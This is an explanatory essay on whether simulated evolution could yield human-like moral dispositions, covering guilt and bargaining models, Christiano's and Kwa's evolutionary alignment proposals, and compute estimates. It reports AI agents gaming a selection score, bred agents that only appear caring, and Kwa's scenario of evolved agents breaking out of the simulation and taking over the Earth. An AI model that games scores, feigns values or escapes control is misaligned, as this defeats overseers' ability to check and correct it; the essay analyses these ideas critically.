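# Can simulated evolution replace real history in producing moral dispositions?

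## What does it mean to replace evolutionary history with a simulation?

Moral dispositions are lasting tendencies to feel, judge and act in moral ways, such as guilt after cheating or care for the helpless. Humans get theirs from natural selection among their ancestors, the history of their cultures, and their own upbringing. Simulated evolution is a computer process in which varied agents inherit traits and the more successful ones leave more copies. Biologists and roboticists use it to study how behaviour evolves, and a few AI researchers, including Paul Christiano and Thomas Kwa, have considered rerunning evolution to get agents with something like human values. The rerun would have to go much faster than the original and leave out most of its detail. Could it still produce agents with moral dispositions like those of humans?

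Guilt is a useful example because people in very different places seem to feel it when they wrong someone. *Emotion without a word* (2006) reports a study in which 229 Rarámuri, from Mexico, and 213 rural Javanese rated 18 situations likely to provoke either guilt or shame. They rated each situation on 29 characteristics that separate the two emotions among international students. On most of these characteristics, both groups distinguished guilt from shame much as the students had, even though the Rarámuri use one word for both.

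In a much larger experiment on how guilt affects behaviour, *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho and colleagues (2025) had 7,978 people play dictator games, in which one person chooses between a selfish and a generous split of money and a stranger has to accept it. Some participants saw what each option would do to the stranger, while others could find out at no cost or choose not to. Across the countries, people chose the generous split less often when they could avoid knowing, and full information made the most difference to those who scored high on a guilt questionnaire. Showing the choices to other strangers made almost no difference. The results are hard to reconcile with the view that guilt is peculiar to the West, although the strength of the effect varied by country. They are indirect evidence about cheating, because nobody in a dictator game betrays a partner.

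*The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* begins its explanation of guilt with favours that people return late or not at all. Someone who helps first may get nothing back, so this kind of cooperation needs something to keep partners honest. Guilt would help by moving a cheat to make amends. *Are self-conscious emotions about the self?* (2024) reports tests on 853 people in the United States and India. The results fit this explanation, since guilt behaved more like a device for limiting harm to people one values than like a private judgment of one's own conduct.

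In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) simulate agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent has a guilt threshold and a guilt level, which starts at zero and rises by one with every defection. An agent whose level passes its threshold gives up some of its payoff to lower the level, and some types then switch to cooperating. When every agent can meet every other, agents that feel guilt regardless of their partner's attitude die out, because guilt-free defectors exploit them. Agents that feel guilt only towards partners who would feel it too can spread if checking the partner's attitude reduces their payoff only slightly, and they do best when guilt reduces it by about as much as cooperating does. On networks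 where agents meet only their neighbours, guilt-prone agents cluster together, and even those that feel guilt regardless of their partner's attitude can survive.

So a population of simulated agents can evolve to behave somewhat like guilty people, but the "guilt" is a counter and a deduction from a score.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Wherever all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stated that the resemblance could come from genes or from culture. Because the conditions are this general, a computer program can meet them without containing any biology.

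Fitness, in this setting, is how many copies or offspring a trait leaves compared with its rivals. In *Understanding Natural Selection*, Gregory (2009) warns against taking the word to mean "strength" or "stamina", and adds that a trait is fit only relative to the current environment. Selection therefore cannot favour a tendency for benefits that it will bring only later.

Spronck and Berendsen (2009) implement all three conditions in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*. They put 200 agents on a 30-by-30 grid with food in some cells.

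- **Variation:** each agent has five to seven rules. A rule tests something, such as the age of the closest agent or the owner's own health, and triggers one of four actions: wander, forage, steal or share.
- **Inheritance:** a child takes each part of its rules from one parent or the other with equal odds, and there is a 2% chance of a random change.
- **Selection:** every agent loses 10 units of health a round and dies at zero. It can mate only after 18 rounds of life and with at least 50 units in hand.

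After 20,000 rounds, about 54% of the agents' actions were foraging, about 46% were stealing and 0.2% were sharing. Nobody had programmed the agents with a tendency to steal. Stealing kept them alive long enough to mate, while sharing lowered the sharer's health and brought nothing in return, because agents could not remember who had helped them.

Other programs replace birth and death with copying. In the guilt model, agent A compares its score with that of agent B and adopts B's strategy with probability

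p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are the two scores and β sets how much the difference counts. With β at 1, as in the main runs, an agent copies a rival who is two points ahead about 88% of the time and one who is two points behind about 12% of the time. With β at 0 every comparison is a coin toss. A run of that sort can serve as a neutral control: inheritance and mutation go on, selection does not, and the comparison shows what selection adds.

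Evolution changes a population without necessarily changing any of its members, as OpenStax's *Common Misconceptions about Evolution* explains to beginners in biology. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and differences in survival and reproduction then sort them. Experience in the ordinary sense changes the individual who has it. People sometimes call evolution the long experience of the species, and guilt one of its lessons, but this isn't literally true. The difference matters for anyone who wants to replace evolution with a simulation.

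*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes small wheeled robots whose genome is a string of bits that sets the connections between eight distance sensors and two wheels. The first generation had random genomes and drove at random. Experimenters scored each robot on how well it moved through a maze and bred from the best, and in fewer than 100 generations most robots drove without hitting anything. The best robots drove at about half their top speed. Their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, so faster robots detected walls too late. No robot could learn this, because its connections could not change during its life. Instead, robots that drove too fast crashed, scored badly and left fewer descendants.

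A simulation of human evolution therefore has to reproduce correctly which tendencies left more descendants, and under what conditions. It does not have to recover ancestral memories, because there are none to recover.

One complication is who or what does the selecting. In the maze experiment, the researchers wrote the scoring rule. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, argues that such systems model artificial selection, the kind farmers practise, and calls the result "robot husbandry". Spronck and Berendsen's program is closer to nature because selection happens through starvation and mating, without anyone ranking the agents, though the researchers still decided how much a theft would yield.

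Winfield's second worry is that somebody must design the first generation by hand, and the few hundred generations that follow rarely take the population far from it. His example is a set of swimming robots that could evolve a better backbone but could never have evolved one from scratch. The guilt model has the same limitation. Its designers supplied the counter, the threshold and the penalty, and the runs tested only whether agents equipped with them would spread. The results are decent evidence about when guilt is advantageous, but very little evidence about how guilt could appear in a population that had nothing like it.

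### Three histories

Genetic evolution explains only part of human morality. It took place in the ancestral environment, the physical and social conditions in which selection shaped human traits. Many authors call this the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. The forum post *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* gives the standard description, hunter-gatherers living on the African savannah in groups of around 50 to 100, though researchers dispute how much of it is right.

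Real history also includes cultural history. Molho's briefing on the 20-country study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, cites Schulz and colleagues, who propose that the Western church made people more generous to strangers by breaking up Europe's kin-based institutions. A change like that works through marriage rules and teaching, and needs no new genes. The size of such effects is unclear. A meta-analysis of 1,506 studies in 70 societies, cited in the same briefing, found that cooperation with strangers differed little between societies.

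Individual upbringing is the last process to shape moral dispositions, and the fastest. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* reviews an experiment in which toddlers believed they had broken an adult's favourite toy. Those who confessed or tried to mend it were later quicker to help that adult with something unrelated. This guilt-like behaviour is associated with helpfulness from about the age of two. Although that is early, children that age have already had two years of other people's reactions, and the children in these experiments were Western, so the finding cannot separate what children inherit from what they learn.

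The three histories need different machinery, and a program called "evolutionary" could contain any of them. The maze robots have only genes. The agents in the guilt model are harder to classify. Cimpeanu and colleagues treat the guilt threshold as part of an agent's genotype, but strategies spread in their model through what they call social learning, in which agents imitate successful neighbours. The model is therefore a loose picture of how guilt got into human genes and a better one of how a custom spreads.

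### What would count as success

PhilPapers' *Evolution of Morality*, a guide to the philosophical literature, says that anyone who explains morality by evolution must first specify what they are explaining, because morality is easy to confuse with altruism, cooperation, prosocial emotion or the ability to follow norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* also distinguishes an evolved capacity to make moral judgements from an evolved influence on their content. Together, these distinctions give three standards that a simulation might meet.

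| Standard | What the simulation must produce |
|---|---|
| A | Agents that cooperate reliably |
| B | Agents with a recognisable moral psychology, such as guilt and a sense of fairness |
| C | Agents that share the particular moral intuitions humans have |

A moral intuition is a quick judgement that something is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning. For instance, most people immediately judge that a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger's.

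Standard A is the easiest to check, because an observer only has to count actions. Spronck and Berendsen, for example, define the "common moral sense" of a society as the mix of actions its adult agents performed in the last 5,000 rounds. Standard B concerns what happens inside the agent, which a count of thefts and gifts can't show. Standard C requires what happens inside the agent to match in detail what happens inside a human.

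These three are only loosely connected, and a later one does not always include the earlier ones. One of the six strategies in the guilt model always cooperates but has no guilt, which is A without B. Another defects in every round and pays the guilt cost without changing its behavior, so it has none of A, even if it has some of B. Humans meet C by definition but do not cooperate reliably. In the 20-country experiment, many participants preferred not to know how their choice would affect someone else. A perfect copy of human intuitions would presumably include that tendency.

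An objection can show that a simulation fails one standard without showing that it fails the others. Suppose that the intuition about parents and children depends on the long helplessness of human infants. A simulated species whose young can fend for themselves from the start might never evolve this intuition, and the simulation would then fail standard C. It could still meet standard A, because members of the species could still interact with the same partners repeatedly and benefit from cooperating. Likewise, a run that ends in steady cooperation meets standard A but may still fail B or C.

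### Making moral agents, or explaining human ones

Someone might run such a simulation to make moral agents or to find out why humans have the intuitions they have. A simulation meant to explain human intuitions needs to resemble the past in the respects that mattered, but one meant to make moral agents doesn't, provided the agents turn out well.

Winfield advises researchers not to use the same system to test an explanation of human origins and to design agents at the same time. An investigator testing an explanation should vary one thing, hold the rest fixed and accept any result, even if the agents steal from each other. A designer adjusts the setup until it produces the desired agents, and after enough adjustments, their appearance is no longer much evidence about human origins.

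Spronck and Berendsen wanted an explanation, but their work shows how easily one purpose can turn into the other. To see whether family ties would produce altruism, they gave their agents children who could not survive without a parent's help. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. When they added a built-in parental instinct, the societies survived, but sharing still made up less than 1% of the actions that came from evolved rules. So they removed the instinct, filled the grid with 900 agents and deleted stealing from the list of possible actions. Of 2,000 runs, 20 ended with a surviving society, and sharing made up about 15% of actions in those societies.

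Spronck and Berendsen count this in favour of the theory that natural selection gave humans a moral sense, but admit that it took "highly specific parameters". The support is thin, because human ancestors never lived in a world where theft was impossible. This is less of a problem for a designer who only wants generous agents. The designer could keep the 20 societies that worked and discard the other 1,980, but would have to keep the remaining agents away from anyone who could steal.

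## Who has proposed rerunning evolution, and what would it cost?

A designer who keeps the 20 generous societies and discards the other 1,980 is choosing agents by their results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers doing this on a much larger scale, as one of several ways to give an AI human values. The method is appealing because evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, but Bostrom rates it "less promising". Evolution searches by repeatedly producing candidates and discarding those that score badly, and a powerful search can find agents that score well but aren't what the designer intended. If the score counted gifts, for example, two agents could score well by passing one coin back and forth forever. The designer could rule out such agents only with a score that captured everything people care about, and writing that score is the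 problem evolution was supposed to solve. Bostrom adds that every candidate, including dangerous ones, has to run before anyone can score it, and that human-like candidates might suffer.

The objection about scoring applies best to artificial selection, such as the breeding of the maze robots. Humans evolved guilt and a sense of fairness without being scored for either. A designer could therefore leave out the moral score, recreate the conditions in which human ancestors lived, and hope that the same tendencies appear. The hard part would be getting those conditions right. Christiano and Kwa both start from something like this idea.

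### Christiano's thought experiment

In 2018 Christiano described a strategy for building an AI, which he called implausible from the outset:

1. Simulate an Earth.
2. Wait for evolution to produce a civilisation of roughly human intelligence, restarting if it doesn't.
3. Test whether the civilisation is "nice".
4. When it is slightly less mature than present-day human civilisation, show it the real world and hand over control.

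The civilisation would live in computers and think much faster than people, so it would soon overtake them. "Nice" here means only that, in the same position, the civilisation would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than run a serious risk of extinction.

Christiano described this strategy to show that some unaligned AIs would be acceptable heirs to the world, not to recommend it. An aligned AI, in his usage, tries to do what its operators want, whereas an evolved civilisation would have aims of its own. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If every civilisation in the universe followed the strategy, each would give up its own world and get another through an alien simulation, which seems better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction. Without the test for niceness,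 selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and collect others as well. Christiano adds that people deciding whether to give up their world can't be sure that they aren't being simulated and tested themselves.

All of this concerns willingness to cooperate, which is closest to standard A. A civilisation could pass the test without anything like human guilt. Christiano offers only a weak intuition about whether a simplified history would do as well as the real one. He doubts that a civilisation would be worth much less because its planet was 10% smaller, or because a smaller population had evolved over more generations.

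The test might also be hard to carry out. One reader replied that people understand alien societies too poorly to predict what one would do with power, and that doing so might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could also rerun the aliens' decisions under many different conditions. For humans, he thought, a simulated population of at most 100,000 might be enough to predict what the modern world would do. Even so, if only one civilisation in ten passes, the project would need ten times the resources. Christiano called the strategy a "hideously intractable way to make an AI". He would still prefer an aligned AI, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

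### Kwa's plan

Thomas Kwa's *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* comes closer to a practical plan. The plan is a fallback in case nobody can work out how to align an AI directly. After about 25 hours of thought, Kwa puts the chance that it is a good idea at under 20%.

Kwa would first look for value-relevant features, meaning those parts of human evolution and culture whose removal would change the resulting values. Possible examples are pair-bonding, brains whose structure depends on genes, and the ability to learn what others are thinking by asking them. Designers would then build a series of training environments with as many of these features as their resources allowed. As the agents approached human ability, the designers would breed selectively for wide moral circles, willingness to cooperate with aliens, and caution about building AI. Kwa thinks this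 selection could at best be as strong as the selection that turned wolves into dogs. If everything worked, the agents would become superintelligent, break out of the simulation, and take over the Earth before anyone built something worse.

The breeding at the end is artificial selection, so Bostrom's objection applies to it directly. An agent that only looked caring would do as well as one that cared. Kwa thinks deception is probably not a big concern if the breeding is brief and stops before the agents surpass humans.

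The plan is practical only if the list of features is short. Kwa gives "significant credence" to the possibility that fewer than 100 features would recover half the value of a future guided by humanity's own considered wishes. This seems to conflict with a common view in AI safety that human values are fragile, so that if one is lost, the rest may be worth little. Without the love of novelty, for instance, people might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. Kwa accepts that a list of values may be fragile, but argues that the process that produced the list may be robust. A small change to human evolution might leave most of what people value intact.

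The distinction is sound, since a simple recipe can have a complicated result. It is much less clear whether human evolution is that kind of recipe. Kwa cites guesses by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, that an AI aligned with elephants or human-like aliens might be about half as good as one aligned with humans. Nobody has tested these guesses. Kwa concedes that the plan is doomed if human values came from many incidental steps that nobody can identify.

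Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that the cost makes the plan moot, because a rival who skipped the evolutionary features would get to powerful AI first. He also thought the result would count as success only by a very low standard, such as being no worse than a "hot-tempered psycho human" raised on another planet. If that is good enough, he wrote, ordinary alignment methods have a decent chance too. Kwa and Byrnes disagree about what evolution would produce. Byrnes has some support from the human record, since real evolution produced plenty of hot-tempered people along with the kind ones. Byrnes also doubted that the agents would stay safe after their release, because competition might favour successors without social instincts, whether the agents built them from scratch or modified themselves.

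Another commenter objected to shortcuts that replace evolution with a standard training method, childhood with downloaded memories and the savannah with a video game, because what remains is "basically training a neural net to do things that seem nice". Jacob Cannell defends a version of this approach in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which proposes taking the brain's mechanisms for empathy and altruism as a model and improving on them through repeated tests in simulated worlds.

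A third commenter thought that basic cooperative values need far less than a simulation of evolution, because most of them may emerge when agents repeatedly play games that can benefit everyone involved. The exception was respect for weaker creatures. The commenter also doubted that even a good simulation would reliably produce the human concept of beauty. If this is right, meeting standard A could take little computation, while standard C could remain out of reach.

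### The cost of every brain in history

Most estimates of the computation in evolution come from people asking how hard it is to build an AI as intelligent as a human. They count operations (single steps of arithmetic), starting with the first nervous systems.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, base their estimate on the number of neurons alive at one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. At 100,000 neurons each, a deliberately high figure, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raise to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about one to about ten billion operations a second, depending on how detailed the model is. They conclude that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. The lower total looks like a slip, because even at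 one operation per neuron per second, their own inputs give about 3 × 10⁴¹.

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar number in a report on when AI might transform the world. Epoch AI, a research group, describes her "evolution anchor" as the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. She assumes that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at a time and that the average one was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10,000 operations a second. That is 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

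The energy supply allows a rough check on Cotra's figure. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate how much computation could have run on the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. They get 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a whole human body. They regard both as upper limits, since most organisms process information less efficiently than people do. Cotra's figure is therefore probably somewhat too high, though not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

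### The human lineage alone

Worms and insects account for most of these totals, and someone interested in guilt or fairness may not need them. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, all the humans alive at any time before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, less than a ten-millionth of the animal total. A simulation could begin with an early human ancestor and follow that lineage only. Suppose that 100,000 of these ancestors were alive at a time, that the run covers 2 million years, and that each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Cotra's figure for a modern human:

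100,000 brains × 2,000,000 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds a year × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 6 × 10³³ operations.

That is about 16 million times less than Cotra's total, but far more than any AI project has used. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their largest models. Outside estimates for the biggest runs of 2025 were a few times 10²⁶ operations, so a reasonable guess for the largest run by late 2026 is between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸. The simulation would need 600,000 times the higher figure. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, closing the gap on a fixed budget would take almost 40 years.

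The estimate is only as good as its inputs, and some of them could be wrong by a very large factor.

| Change to the estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 × 10³³ |
| 10 million ancestors alive at a time | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| 500 ancestors alive at a time | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Start 6 million years ago, near the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Simplest neuron models | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Most detailed neuron models | 6 × 10³⁹ |

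The detail of the simulated neurons affects the amount of computation by far the most, changing the total by a factor of ten billion. With the simplest neuron models, the run would need only 60 times as much computation as a training run of 10²⁸ operations, but no foreseeable computer could manage the run with the most detailed ones. Nobody knows how much detail is needed to produce moral dispositions.

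### Which savings are real?

Kwa is confident that a simulation could save several orders of magnitude of compute by avoiding inefficiencies in real evolution. One of Kwa's examples is that humans carry bodies about 50 times as heavy as their brains. Leaving out bodies wouldn't lower the estimate above, though, because it counts only brains.

Kwa also points out that humans take about 20 years to grow up and have children, while a simulated newborn could be given its memories ready-made. If this shortened a generation to one year, the total would fall by a factor of 20. But it would also remove childhood, which the simulation must keep if the intuition about parents and children depends on it.

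Kwa adds that real populations need more than 500 members to avoid inbreeding, but simulated ones don't. Going from 100,000 ancestors to 500 would already cut the computation by a factor of 200. But chance outweighs weak selection in small populations, so a moral tendency with a slight advantage could easily disappear.

With both the shorter generations and the smaller population, the total drops to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ operations, or 160 to 1,600 times the compute used in the largest training run. Kwa thinks that AI developers might agree to use an evolutionary method that cost three times as much as the unsafe alternative, but perhaps not 1,000 times as much. So even on generous assumptions, the plan's cost is in or near the range where Kwa expects it to fail.

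Kwa's last, more speculative saving is to replace evolution with gradient descent, the method that trains most modern AI by changing a network's settings in small steps that improve a numerical score. Kwa suggests that evolution is similar, since both search for improvements close to what already exists. That may be so, but someone has to supply the score for gradient descent, whereas in natural selection, surviving and leaving descendants is enough. A designer who switched methods would have to write down what counts as doing well, which raises Bostrom's objection again.

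Shulman and Bostrom also expect that the computation needed could be greatly reduced, perhaps by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, though they say they have little basis for choosing among these. Much natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and an engineer could skip those and select for reasoning ability directly. The argument is weaker for morality, because disease may be part of the reason people feel disgust, including at conduct they think wrong.

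### The world around the brains

Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate leaves out the environment. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so the simulation has to compute that too, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. Sempere doesn't know how much this would add. By his figures, the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer built to model the atmosphere performs 6 × 10¹⁶.

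Simulating the 100,000 brains of the human lineage would take 10²⁰ operations for every simulated second. Giving each brain its own copy of Minecraft would add only 0.05% to that, and running the weather computer at full power for every simulated second would add 0.06%. A commenter on Sempere's post proposed near-photorealistic graphics for every human-sized creature, at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, which would add 50%.

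The simulation needs an enormous amount of computation only if it has to track matter in fine detail. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. It is hard to see why guilt would depend on molecular detail. Still, less detailed simulations leave out a lot that might matter. For example, a weather model can predict a drought without representing the last waterhole or the two families who have to share it.

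### Restarts and the first generation

All of these totals assume that a single run is enough. Shulman and Bostrom explain that evolution's one success on Earth is poor evidence for this, because everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rarely that happens. Ahuja and Schmidt's list includes up to six extra orders of magnitude to account for this. Starting with early humans avoids the worst of the problem, because the simulation no longer has to get from worms to apes. It would still have to repeat the last 2 million years, and if only one run in 1,000 ended with anything like human morality, the total would be 6 × 10³⁶.

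One of Kwa's commenters thought that a rerun from chimpanzees might well produce creatures with fairly similar values, while a rerun from the first RNA would have difficulty producing them. But a run that begins with an ape needs a working simulation of an ape's brain and of how genes build it. Winfield's swimming robots, which could improve a backbone but never evolve one, suggest how much would depend on that first generation, which nobody knows how to make. The same commenter thought it would be easier to start from the human genome and simulate its growth into a person. Bostrom similarly says of copying the brain's way of acquiring values that anyone who could emulate brains accurately enough could begin with an adult who already has human values.

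## What moral behaviour has evolved in simulations so far?

Existing simulations start with something much simpler than an ape's brain or a human genome. In most of them, an agent is a fixed strategy or a few dozen numbers, and it repeatedly faces the same decision, such as whether to share food. These agents begin with no human knowledge, unlike newer ones that run on language models. Some have evolved to cooperate, to make sacrifices for relatives, or to split things equally, while others have evolved to rob each other. Which behaviour evolves depends in large part on which agents meet each other.

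The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this line of work famous in the early 1980s with computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy called Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, did well against a wide range of rivals. In *Evolution and the social contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) works through a small version. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. Over a whole match, two Tit for Tat players can expect 7.5 points each, and two constant defectors can expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector can expect 7 and the Tit for Tat player 4. Tit for Tat therefore spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population already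 plays it, so the model explains how cooperation lasts once it is common but not how it starts. A population split evenly between the two strategies ends up always defecting.

### Dividing a cake

People who have cooperated to get something still have to divide it. Skyrms modelled this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) as a game in which two agents each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands together exceed the whole cake, neither agent gets anything. In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) note that human players often demand half, and count this among the behaviours that game theory has trouble explaining. Half is hard to explain because it is not the only sensible demand. In an example from *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999), a player who knows that the other will demand 10% does best by demanding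 90%.

The simplest version of the model has three strategies. Modest agents demand 1/3 of the cake, fair agents 1/2 and greedy agents 2/3. The table gives the share that the agent on the left receives.

| Agent | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The population then changes by replicator dynamics, a rule by which strategies with above-average payoffs grow as a share of the population:

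new share = old share × (average payoff of the strategy ÷ average payoff of the population).

Skyrms interprets this as cultural evolution, in which agents imitate strategies in proportion to their success. The same rule can describe asexual organisms that leave offspring in proportion to the cake they get.

If agents meet at random, the population can settle into one of two states. In the first, everybody is fair and gets 1/2. A greedy newcomer would get nothing, and a modest one would get 1/3. In the second, half the population is greedy and half is modest. Both types average 1/3, and a fair newcomer would average only 1/4 because half of its partners would be greedy. Everybody does worse in this state than in the fair one, since the cake goes to waste whenever two greedy agents meet, but no agent can do better by changing its demand alone.

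### One generation, worked through

Suppose 50% of the population is modest, 10% is fair and 40% is greedy. With random pairing, modest agents get 1/3 whoever they meet. Greedy agents get 2/3 half the time, which also averages 1/3. Fair agents get 1/2 in the 60% of meetings where the partner isn't greedy, so they average 0.3. The population averages 0.33, so the proportion of fair agents falls from 10% to 10% × 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or about 9.1%.

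Now suppose agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, which is called correlated interaction. Skyrms measures it with a coefficient *e*. An agent whose type makes up a share *x* of the population meets its own type with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*), and its chance of meeting any other type is multiplied by 1 − *e*. With *e* at 0.2, a fair agent meets another fair agent 28% of the time instead of 10%, and a greedy one 32% of the time instead of 40%. The fair agent's average payoff rises to 0.34. Greedy agents now meet modest ones only 40% of the time, so their average payoff drops to about 0.27.

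| | Modest | Fair | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average payoff, random pairing | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Share one generation later | 50.5% | 9.1% | 40.4% |
| Average payoff, *e* = 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.267 |
| Share one generation later | 54.2% | 11.1% | 34.7% |

The two populations keep moving in these directions until the one with random pairing is half greedy and half modest and the correlated one is entirely fair. With a coefficient of 0.2, every starting mix that contains any fair agents ends up fair.

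Without correlation, the result depends on where the population starts. Alexander and Skyrms tested a finer version in which agents divide ten dimes. From 100,000 random starting points, 62,209 populations became entirely fair. Another 27,469 ended as a mixture of agents demanding four dimes and agents demanding six, and most of the rest ended as a mixture of agents demanding three and agents demanding seven. When the money was cut into larger or smaller units, the proportion of populations that became fair stayed between 57% and 63%. Fairness is therefore the most likely outcome, but a model in which it evolves only about three times in five doesn't explain very well why human players choose it so consistently.

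Random experiments could eventually move a population out of a state where some members demand four dimes and the rest demand six. One-third of the members demand six, and a fair agent does better than the others only if that share falls below one-fifth. Alexander and Skyrms point out that in a population of 10,000, 1,334 greedy agents would have to try being fair at the same moment. This will happen if the process goes on forever, but it may not happen within a period as short as human history.

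### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms then put 10,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. Each agent played the ten-dime game with its eight nearest neighbours and copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had done better than it had. Fairness took over in more than 99.5% of runs. This took about 16 generations on average, while populations with random pairing took 46 to settle. In all the runs where fairness did not take over, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had been fair at the start.

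Unlike in the earlier model, agents here meet neighbours and copy the best performer. To separate the effects of these two changes, Alexander and Skyrms gave agents a new random set of "neighbours" every generation. The number of runs reaching the fair outcome then fell from 9,972 in 10,000 to 6,833. A softer copying rule made almost no difference, so the improvement came from keeping the same neighbours.

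A fair agent inside a cluster of fair agents collects five dimes from each of its eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A greedy agent at the border who demands six can collect at most 30, because three of its neighbours are fair and it gets nothing from them. Agents at the border therefore copy the fair ones, and the cluster grows. An agent who demands nine dimes can briefly do better, collecting 45 from five very modest neighbours and nothing from the other three. Its neighbours then copy it, but the new greedy agents get nothing from one another, so the fair agents soon win back more than they lost.

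Local interaction can also favour harmful behaviour. Skyrms describes a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that makes a poison harmless to itself but deadly to other strains, though making it reduces the strain's own reproduction. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners can't establish themselves, because they do too little damage to other strains to make up for reproducing less. In a dish where bacteria affect mainly their neighbours, a clump of poisoners can take over. A simulation with realistic neighbourhoods could therefore produce spite as well as fairness, depending on what its agents can do to each other.

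### The dispute over who meets whom

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, published the most detailed criticism of Skyrms's model. They accept that a simple model can explain human behaviour without describing the psychology behind it, but only if it meets three conditions:

- **Representative:** situations like the game must have been common enough in the ancestral environment.
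- **Robust:** the result must survive changes to the starting conditions and other settings.
- **Flexible:** more than one mechanism could produce the behaviour, and the model could stand for more than one process, such as genetic evolution or imitation.

It is hard to say how representative the cake game is. Our ancestors had no referee who collected sealed demands and took the cake away if the demands were too high. D'Arms and colleagues allow that meat might spoil while hunters argue over it, or that a fight might do more harm than the meat is worth, and either would have much the same effect as the referee. But hunters who share meat usually know each other. If they know who is greedy, they can to some extent choose whom they deal with, so the assumption of random pairing no longer fits.

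Skyrms's correlation has a related problem, because it makes every type meet its own kind more often. This helps fair agents and makes no difference to modest ones, but it is the worst possible arrangement for greedy agents, who get nothing when they meet each other and would do better to seek out modest agents. D'Arms and colleagues grant that some correlation is plausible if children inherit their strategies or learn them from their parents. They see much less reason to expect it among people who choose strategies by working out what will benefit them most, and the model is supposed to cover that process too.

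They tested this with their own simulation. When only fair agents sought each other out, with a coefficient of 0.2, the mixture of greedy and modest agents was again a stable outcome. When greedy agents also avoided one another, to the same degree, the range of starting points leading to that mixture grew by about 67%. Adding a penalty for searching increased it by about another 13%, because modest agents deal with anyone and so avoided the penalty. All three settings seem more realistic than one that forces greedy agents together.

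In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defends replicator dynamics as a model of imitation and argues that the bargaining game applies to social exchange quite generally. He considers the game at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. He gives a more technical reply in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, where he proves that with a coefficient of 0.2, small changes to the equations leave the result intact. The proof also covers any other rule under which above-average strategies become more common and below-average ones become rarer, so the result doesn't depend on the exact form of replicator dynamics.

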